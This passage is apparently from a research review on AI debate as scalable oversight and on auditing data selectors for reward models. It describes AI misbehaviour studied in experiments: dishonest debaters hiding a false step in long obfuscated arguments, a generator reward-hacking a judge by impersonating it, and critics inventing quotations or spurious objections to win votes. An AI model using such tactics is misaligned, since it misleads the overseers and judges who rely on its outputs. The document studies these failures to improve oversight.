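Exactly one step is false. It is the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If the honest debater disputes the first step, the dishonest one picks another unsettled statement $B$ and defends $A$ with $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. If $A$ is false, exactly one of these is false too. Splitting every step this way seven times gives 128 steps, only one of them false, and the honest debater can only say that each has a less than 1% chance of being the false one.

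In an ordinary debate, the subclaims have to sound like an honest debater's. Barnes and Christiano suggest that a dishonest debater use subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. As far as they could tell, this produced arguments indistinguishable from honest ones for every physics problem they studied.

A simpler example uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false. To show which one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which may be too hard for either debater.

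### The dilemma

The problem for the judge follows from four premises.

1. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false answer in which neither debater can find the error.
2. The judge has time to check only a few steps.
3. Some true answers also need long arguments that a single wrong step would ruin.
4. An honest debater can't convince the judge that its opponent would have found an error if there had been one.

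When one debater presents a long argument and the other insists that it contains an error but can't find it, the judge can't tell whether the argument is sound, because the steps that the judge checks are almost always correct either way. If the judge trusts such arguments, dishonest debaters win with them, but if the judge doesn't, honest debaters lose whenever the truth needs a long argument.

If a judge checks one of an argument's 100 subclaims at random and accepts the argument when that subclaim is true, an argument with one false subclaim will pass 99% of the time, and a sound argument will always pass. If these two kinds of argument are equally common, passing the check raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. The judge would have to check 95 subclaims to be 95% sure that the argument is sound.

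The dilemma disappears if the judge can check everything, but then the debate isn't needed. It also becomes much milder if an argument fails only when many of its subclaims are false. If an unsound argument had to contain 20 false subclaims out of 100, 13 successful checks would make the judge 95% sure that the argument was sound.

Barnes and Christiano's attempts to write out honest physics arguments give the third premise some support. Two of the arguments had already reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim.

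The fourth premise is easier to attack. In the huge-number example, an honest debater could explain that a proof about the quick test is short and easy to check, while a search for factors is not. Failure to find an error in the proof would then be evidence that the proof is correct. Barnes and Christiano accept this, but think that an expert's suspicion often rests on experience with many similar problems, which the expert can't explain to a layperson step by step. That seems right for some knowledge. But their evidence is a handful of constructed examples in one subject, which show that the problem can arise but are little guide to how often a trained debater would exploit it.

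### Prover-estimator debate

One earlier protocol makes the debaters write out the complete argument, which stops obfuscation but gives up the main advantage of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep that advantage by changing what the honest opponent has to do. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, only has to give probabilities instead of finding the error.

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. The protocol draws "true" or "false" with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small payment if the draw matches her answer.
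2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains or loses depending on the result.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
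6. In the last round, a human judges the current claim directly, and this verdict replaces the draw.

Alice's payoff in each round is

$$\frac{s\,(z - \hat p)}{\rho^{k}},$$

and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign. Here $\hat p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and $z$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise. Alice's statement $s$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number of rounds still to come is $k$, and $\rho$ is a constant greater than 1, so the stakes rise towards the end, where the human decides.

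Suppose Alice uses the obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then assigns each subclaim a probability of 99% and the conclusion a probability of zero. If Alice picks a subclaim for the human to check and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so she gains nothing on average. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

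This is also why Bob gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If he treated the subclaims as independent, all 100 would be true with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. His first estimate for the conclusion was close to zero, so it would then look too low, and Alice could collect the difference.

Bob therefore needs only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, a property called computational indistinguishability. A test here takes a question, Bob's probabilities and a list of answers to the subclaims. For any test Alice has the computing power to run, the average result over many questions must be nearly the same whether the answers are correct or drawn from Bob's probabilities. Alice's choice of a subclaim and a direction is such a test, so she can't gain much from it.

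To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start by giving every combination the same probability. If some test can tell the probabilities from the truth, they shift the probabilities to reduce the difference, then look for another test. They show that a limited number of corrections is enough, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. But every correction uses the correct answers, so nobody could run this procedure on a question that is in doubt. Training would have to find a good Bob some other way. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to introduce the 100 subclaims in several layers.

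### What the proof guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does, where $d$ is the number of times the debate splits a claim. If she gives the right answer to only a share $c$ of questions, a good Bob can hold her to

$$\frac{c}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. With $\rho = 4$ and one split, honesty earns at least 0.0625, and an Alice who is right 70% of the time earns at most 0.044 plus the error.

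Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, $\rho = 100$.

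An honest Alice can lose with such a chain. Bob can claim that one of her 100 steps is false even when all of them are true, and she then gains only 0.01 by having the human check one step. With $\rho = 4$, that is less than the 0.0625 she would receive if Bob were truthful, so Bob gains by lying. Setting $\rho$ to 100 would remove this incentive but shrink her reward for honesty to 0.0001 with one split. For chains in which every step matters, the protocol's training signal is no stronger than that of a debate that picks steps to check at random.

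Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore resolve the dilemma by distrusting fragile arguments. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from a fragile argument, since the limit on her reward doesn't depend on stability. An honest Alice has to look for a sturdier argument, and some true answers may not have one. This limitation is reasonable for empirical questions, where many pieces of evidence usually support the same answer, but serious for mathematics. The paper suggests that debaters could use a proof-checking program for mathematical steps.

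The result also assumes that the human's final judgements are correct and that Bob keeps adapting to Alice's current strategy during training. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error, which the 2026 version corrects by defining stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Neither role learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and deny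 that scale explains the failure. That denial is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models and shallow debates. An experiment whose prover can't break down a claim doesn't test the protocol, and this one didn't test obfuscated arguments.

### Judges who can see the evidence

Most experiments use simpler debates and compare them with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer without an opponent. Early studies hid a text from the judge, who saw only the quotes the debaters chose to reveal. The 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared the two methods. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, but consultancy showed no such gain. The researchers had to train a better-calibrated judge first, because an earlier one believed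 consultants about 90% of the time.

In those studies, an opponent could help the judge just by quoting a passage that the other side had left out. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that on some questions the best arguments from both sides may be too complex for the judge, which would lead to a stalemate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score relative to consultancy. The score averages the F1 for correct and incorrect solutions.

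| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not significant. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had seen a critique. In the other three, the critic was better than the judge at this, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but these differences plausibly explain the results. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came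 from a single critique.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

| Judge | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
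| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people is significant ($p = 0.028$), but it doesn't show that they learned the truth from the debate. They began below 50% because the experiment was designed so that about half of them would hold a false belief. A debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group began at about 50%, so confusion could not have helped it. The models began at about 85%, where confusion can only hurt, which may partly explain why their results were worse.

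A group whose votes were weighted by confidence did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is harder to explain by guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from significant ($p = 1.0$).

### Training against a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method on mathematics problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both a generator, which wrote solutions, and a critic, which attacked them. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

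Without a critic, the generator learned to persuade the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about the same, and the generator kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

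Debate mainly kept the judge from getting worse. This is valuable because without an answer key, developers can't tell when to stop training. But it worked only after the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words on the critic. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. The limits also cut off an honest critic that needs more space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, models in debate training learn to exploit the judge by default.

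The critic still used tricks that resembled attempts to confuse the judge. Against the normal judge, it pointed to steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely said that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge more reliable and nearly restored the generator's accuracy, even though the generator's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

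A separate test gives some support to the fourth premise of the dilemma. The researchers trained a critic on the correct answers in two ways. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately, but improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator also became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the problems in that experiment were easier and that the model could already solve most of them. With fewer real errors to find, a critic would mostly have to invent them.

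It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) replaced training with selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and the researchers picked those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an unselected critique removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on programming, puzzles or formal proofs.

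Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Both results may be right. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples puts only mild pressure on the generator and treats each question separately, so the generator can't learn a trick that works on every question. A long training run gives it time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit of sampling, and also that its 28 questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

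## Tests that separate informative cases from confusing ones

Debate experiments mostly use problems with known answers, so researchers can tell when the judge is wrong. A developer who runs a selector on new cases has no answer key, only scores that may reward confusion. Five tests help show whether the selector is finding informative cases or confusing ones. With small changes, they work for preference labelling, curiosity, self-play, red-teaming and debate.

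| Test | Good result | Bad result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant cases that have no answer | They score no higher than ordinary cases | They crowd the top of the ranking | Writing the cases |
| Label cases twice | Labellers agree nearly as often on selected cases as on random ones | Agreement on selected cases is close to chance | A second label per case |
| Ask a stronger evaluator | Most selected cases have a clear answer that the learner got wrong | Many have no answer, or the labels are wrong | Expert time |
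| Train on as many random cases | Selected cases produce a better model | Random cases do as well or better | A second set of labels and more training |
| Measure improvement on held-out cases | Accuracy rises on new cases with gold labels | Only the selector's own reward rises | A reliable test set |

### Planting cases that have no answer

This test needs no labels. The developer writes perhaps 100 unanswerable cases and a similar answerable version of each, adds them to the pool and compares their scores. In preference labelling, an unanswerable case can be two copies of the same response. In self-play, it can be a word problem with a necessary number removed. In red-teaming, the developer can write harmless responses that sound dangerous, and in debate, a hidden coin toss can decide the answer. The television in curiosity research serves the same purpose. If the planted unanswerable cases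 make up 1% of the pool but 10% of the selector's picks, the selector picks them ten times as often as random selection would. A selector that writes its own cases has no pool, but the developer can still calculate the reward each planted case would receive.

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) randomly changed the labels of 10% of their training examples. Selectors that chose examples with high loss, meaning a large error on the given label, picked far more of these mislabeled examples than random selection did. This test only suits selectors that can see the labels. Testing a selector that decides which examples to label requires unanswerable questions instead.

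A low score for a planted ambiguous question isn't always reassuring, because the model may have missed the ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that questions with several valid answers raise language models' uncertainty scores, while ambiguous questions lower them because the models settle on one reading and answer confidently. The test also covers only the kinds of confusion that the developer thought of. A challenger may find others during training, so the developer should keep checking what the challenger writes.

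### Labelling cases twice

Two people independently label selected and random cases from the same pool, without knowing which are which. If each picks the more popular answer with probability $p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Two labellers who each independently prefer a given response with probability $p$ agree 50% of the time if they are purely guessing, 58% if $p = 0.7$ and 82% if $p = 0.9$. The test needs random cases because labellers often disagree about ordinary comparisons too. Some public preference datasets, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer3, already have several annotations per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such datasets, and a developer could try a selector on them without buying new labels.

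Low agreement doesn't prove that a case is confusing, since it can also come from near-ties or real differences in preference. Asking the same labellers again a few days later helps, because those with firm but opposing views will repeat their answers and those who guessed often won't. High agreement can mislead too, since labellers may share a mistake.

A model that answers without random sampling gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Rewording the question adds variation, but *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) warns that equivalent wordings can produce spurious disagreement, and that different meanings can lead to the same answer. The paper instead estimates ambiguity from the question's possible interpretations, without generating answers.

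### Asking a stronger evaluator

A stronger evaluator can audit a sample of the selector's picks, even if using it to label the training data would be too expensive. This evaluator might be an expert with more time or a model with a reference answer. It should see selected and random cases mixed together, without the original labels, and must be able to mark a case as unanswerable and explain why. The developer also has to check the learner's current prediction, because a clear case that the learner already gets right teaches it little.

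Checking a case with a model costs much less than checking it with a person. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of scoring an example with GPT-4o at about $0.005, compared with an earlier estimate of $0.67 for a human preference label. But the model may share the errors of the evaluator it is supposed to check, and a high score from it doesn't make a case good training data. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), selecting comparisons by GPT-4's scores sometimes made the trained model worse, and the most valuable comparisons differed from model to model.

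### Training on selected and random cases

The direct test of a selector is to train one model on the cases it picks and another on the same number of random cases, then compare them on held-out cases that represent the intended use. For self-play, the control is an untrained challenger, and for debate it can be an unselected critique. Each condition needs several training runs. The test set also has to be large, because with 1,000 cases and accuracy near 75%, sampling error alone is about 1.4 percentage points for each model. The test labels should come from a better source than the training labels, or a learner that copies the labellers' mistakes will be scored as correct.

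A selector could waste half the labelling budget on confusing cases and still appear to work. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after replacing some of their labels with random ones. The score on RewardBench was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.757 with half of them random and 0.532 with all of them random. The reward model with half its labels random therefore kept 72% of the original model's advantage over one trained only on random labels.

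### Reducible held-out loss

The training comparison gives one result for a whole set of cases. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to know how much each labelled example would help. In principle, they could train on the example and see how far the loss on held-out data falls, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut:

$$\log p(y_{\text{ho}} \mid D, (x,y)) - \log p(y_{\text{ho}} \mid D) = L(y \mid x; D) - L(y \mid x; D, D_{\text{ho}}).$$

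Here $(x,y)$ is the example with its label, $D$ is the training data so far, $D_{\text{ho}}$ is the held-out data with labels $y_{\text{ho}}$, and $L$ is the loss, defined as the negative log-probability of the label. The left side measures how much the example would help predict the held-out labels. The right side, which is easier to estimate, measures how much the held-out data would help predict the example's label.

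The last term would still require retraining at every step. Mindermann and colleagues replace it with the loss of a second model trained once, on the held-out data alone:

$$\text{RHO-loss} = L(y \mid x; D) - L(y \mid x; D_{\text{ho}}).$$

The table shows four examples with invented losses in bits.

| Example | Current model's loss | Held-out model's loss | RHO-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
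| Coin toss | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

RHO-loss ranks the learnable example above the mislabelled one, whereas selecting by the current model's loss would reverse that order. The RHO-loss score resembles learning progress, but the second model, whose loss is subtracted, has never trained on the example and so can't have memorised its label.

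At each step of the experiments, the selector scored a large random batch and the model trained on the top-scoring tenth. The table shows final image recognition accuracy.

| Images | Highest loss | Random | RHO-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomised | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomised | 4% | 50% | 60% |
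| Clothing-1M, collected from the web | 65% | 70% | 72% |

Choosing the examples with the highest loss beat random choice on the original CIFAR-10, but performed very badly when some labels were randomised. On Clothing-1M, which has many wrong labels, RHO-loss reached 69% accuracy in 2 passes through the data, while random choice took 30. The model trained on held-out data could be small and inaccurate, and one such model was reused for many training runs.

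RHO-loss needs labels, so it can't decide which cases to send to labellers, but it can score a sample of the selector's picks once they have been labelled. It only detects errors that the held-out data doesn't predict. If labellers consistently prefer longer answers, the held-out model learns that preference too, and labels that reflect it look learnable. Rare but legitimate cases look like noise when the held-out set has few similar examples.

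Later tests on language models gave mixed results. *No Train No Gain* (2023) used RHO-loss to pretrain BERT, an early language model, on web text. After 24 hours, the validation loss was 2.16 with RHO-loss and 2.10 with ordinary training. In a 12-hour test that excluded the time spent on selection, RHO-loss had a slightly lower validation loss (2.19 against 2.21) but did worse on a set of language tasks. *Rho-1* (2024) applies the same subtraction to single tokens and trains on those with the largest difference. *ESLM* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that Rho-1 used 12% more computation than ordinary training.

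Results for fine-tuning are better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, avoid training a second model. They put three similar held-out examples in the prompt and measure how much these reduce the loss on the candidate, then give candidates with larger reductions more weight in training. When they used this weighting in DPO on AI-labelled comparisons, GPT-4o judged the model's answers closer to the reference answers than those of a model trained without weighting 61% to 65% of the time. The method did about as well as RHO-loss and added 1.5% to the training time, compared with roughly 10% for RHO-loss.

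These win rates come from single training runs, and they measure similarity to the kind of answer in the held-out set, a similarity the method is designed to increase. Still, the idea is more likely to help in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy, and RHO-loss often had a larger advantage in the image experiments when the labels were noisier. They caution that the held-out set must be clean and representative.

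### Dataset maps

Dataset maps use the course of training to find suspect labels. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability $p_e$ that a model gives to an example's label after each of $E$ passes through the data. They then calculate its average, called confidence, and its standard deviation, called variability:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}.$$

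An example with probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 is easy. The model's predictions fluctuate on an example with 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and are consistently wrong on one with 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03. Karamcheti and colleagues used such maps to find their clusters of unlearnable questions.

To test whether persistent errors indicate wrong labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions. The retrained model had low confidence in the flipped labels. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise flipped labels from confidence alone and used it to flag likely mislabelled examples in the original data. Two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. In SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared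 with 4% of the unflagged ones. In WinoGrande, the shares were 67% and 13%, but the flagged sample must have been small because the classifier flagged only 31 examples in all.

Examples on which the model's predictions varied were often useful. Training on the most variable third of WinoGrande gave 87.6% accuracy on a separate test, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for the whole dataset. But when the researchers used only the most variable 17%, the model learned nothing until they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

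Finding bad labels doesn't guarantee that removing them helps. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) compared filtering three Russian text collections with dataset maps to removing the same number of examples at random. Map-based filtering beat random removal on all three, by 0.2, 1.4 and 5.9 points, but never beat training on the unfiltered data. A different method, which flags a label when models trained on the rest of the data confidently predict another one, improved on the unfiltered data in one collection, by 1.3 points. Each result seems to come from a single run. In the smallest collection, randomly removing 11% of the examples lowered the score by 5.9 points, which suggests that chance differences were large.

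With preference data, a persistent error may also mean that the case is too hard for the model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models by DPO on half of a dataset and measured their loss on the other half. Training on the comparisons with the highest loss made the final model worse, and leaving them out raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, by 9 to 16 points. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so they conclude that wrong labels were not the main cause. This rules out mostly reversed labels but not arbitrary ones, which would be just as arbitrary after flipping. Their comparison of model sizes is better evidence that the cases were too hard. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, so the larger model could learn from some comparisons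 that only harmed the smaller one.

Lee and colleagues also map the data, but their axes are the average quality of the responses to a prompt and the spread in their quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by DPO on different thirds of the data. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 17.7% with good responses of similar quality, 13.5% with a random third and 8.6% with the widest spread, compared with 18.2% for the full dataset. These results conflict with ActiveUltraFeedback, where large gaps in quality worked best. The two studies used different responses and benchmarks, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

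### How good reward models' uncertainty estimates are

*RewardUQ* (2026) tests the uncertainty estimates on which many selectors depend. It compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that read the internal representation of a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the model's own layers;
- a model trained by DPO that scores each response 20 times with different parts randomly switched off;
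- a single linear layer on a frozen model, with a formula for the uncertainty in its weights.

Each method gives every response a reward and a margin of error. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The main score increases with confident correct predictions and decreases with confident wrong ones:

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are how many of each were confident. If 400 of 800 correct predictions and 40 of 200 wrong ones are confident, the score is 0.37.

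The linear layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better when both trained on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. The starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. Some runs began with general-purpose Qwen 3 models and others with versions already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The two methods that keep the model frozen gained the most from these specialised versions, because they can only use distinctions that the model's representation already contains. With a general-purpose start, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

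Most earlier studies began with general-purpose models, so the starting model, as well as selection by uncertainty, may explain some of their disappointing results. But a model already trained on 26 million comparisons may also have less left to learn from new ones. *RewardUQ* did not test whether selecting cases by these estimates improves training. It also assumes that the Bradley-Terry rule accounts for all the noise in the labels, so a good score doesn't show that a method can identify comparisons on which labellers guess. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found similar inconsistency. Reward models were generally more accurate on their most confident predictions than on randomly chosen ones, but for most methods the size of the benefit varied between datasets.

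### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team is training a reward model, and its selector picks the comparisons on which an ensemble disagrees most. The team shuffles 200 of these together with 200 random comparisons from the same pool. Two labellers independently choose the better response in each. Experts who can't see the labels then decide which response is better, or that neither is. At five minutes per label and fifteen per expert decision, the audit takes 167 hours of work.

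| | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts find a better response** | **110** | **170** |
| Both labellers right | 65 | 133 |
| Labellers split | 39 | 35 |
| Both labellers wrong | 6 | 2 |
| **Experts find neither better** | **90** | **30** |
| Labellers agree | 45 | 15 |
| Labellers split | 45 | 15 |
| **Reward model wrong, where one response is better** | **47** | **24** |

The labellers agree on 116 of the selected comparisons (58%) and 150 of the random ones (75%). The gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But 58% agreement could mean that labellers are 70% reliable on every comparison, or that 16% of the comparisons are obvious and the labellers guess on the rest. The experts' decisions show that the selected comparisons fall between these two cases, since 45% have no better response and the labels are right 77% of the time on the others.

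The selector finds three times as many unanswerable comparisons as random choice, but also about twice as many of the reward model's mistakes. The difference in mistakes is less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 19 percentage points.

Suppose the team trains on one label per comparison, and labellers are equally accurate whether or not the reward model is right. Of the 200 selected labels, 36 would then correct the reward model, 15 would wrongly contradict it and 90 would be arbitrary. Of the random labels, 21 would correct it, 17 would wrongly contradict it and 30 would be arbitrary. Labellers probably do worse on comparisons that the reward model gets wrong, so the 36 and 21 corrections are likely to be overestimates.

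Dropping the comparisons on which the labellers disagreed would barely help. Two labellers who guess still agree half the time, so 39% of the remaining selected comparisons would still have no better response, down from 45%. The team would also lose 39 comparisons in which one response is better.

The experts' reasons suggest a better remedy, which is to have a program remove pairs of nearly identical responses before selection. Such pairs make up 52 of the 90 unanswerable comparisons. Another 23 depend on what the user wanted, and 15 depend on facts that the experts couldn't check. Removing the 52 would leave 148 selected comparisons. One response is better in 74% of these, and 32% expose a mistake by the reward model, compared with 12% of the random comparisons.

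The team should therefore add this filter, let the selector replace the comparisons it removes, and audit a smaller sample of the new picks, because the selector may pick another kind of confusing case. If the sample looks good, the team can train reward models on filtered and random comparisons and test them on held-out ones. This training is needed because the audit counts the mistakes that labels could correct but doesn't measure how much the reward model learns from those labels.
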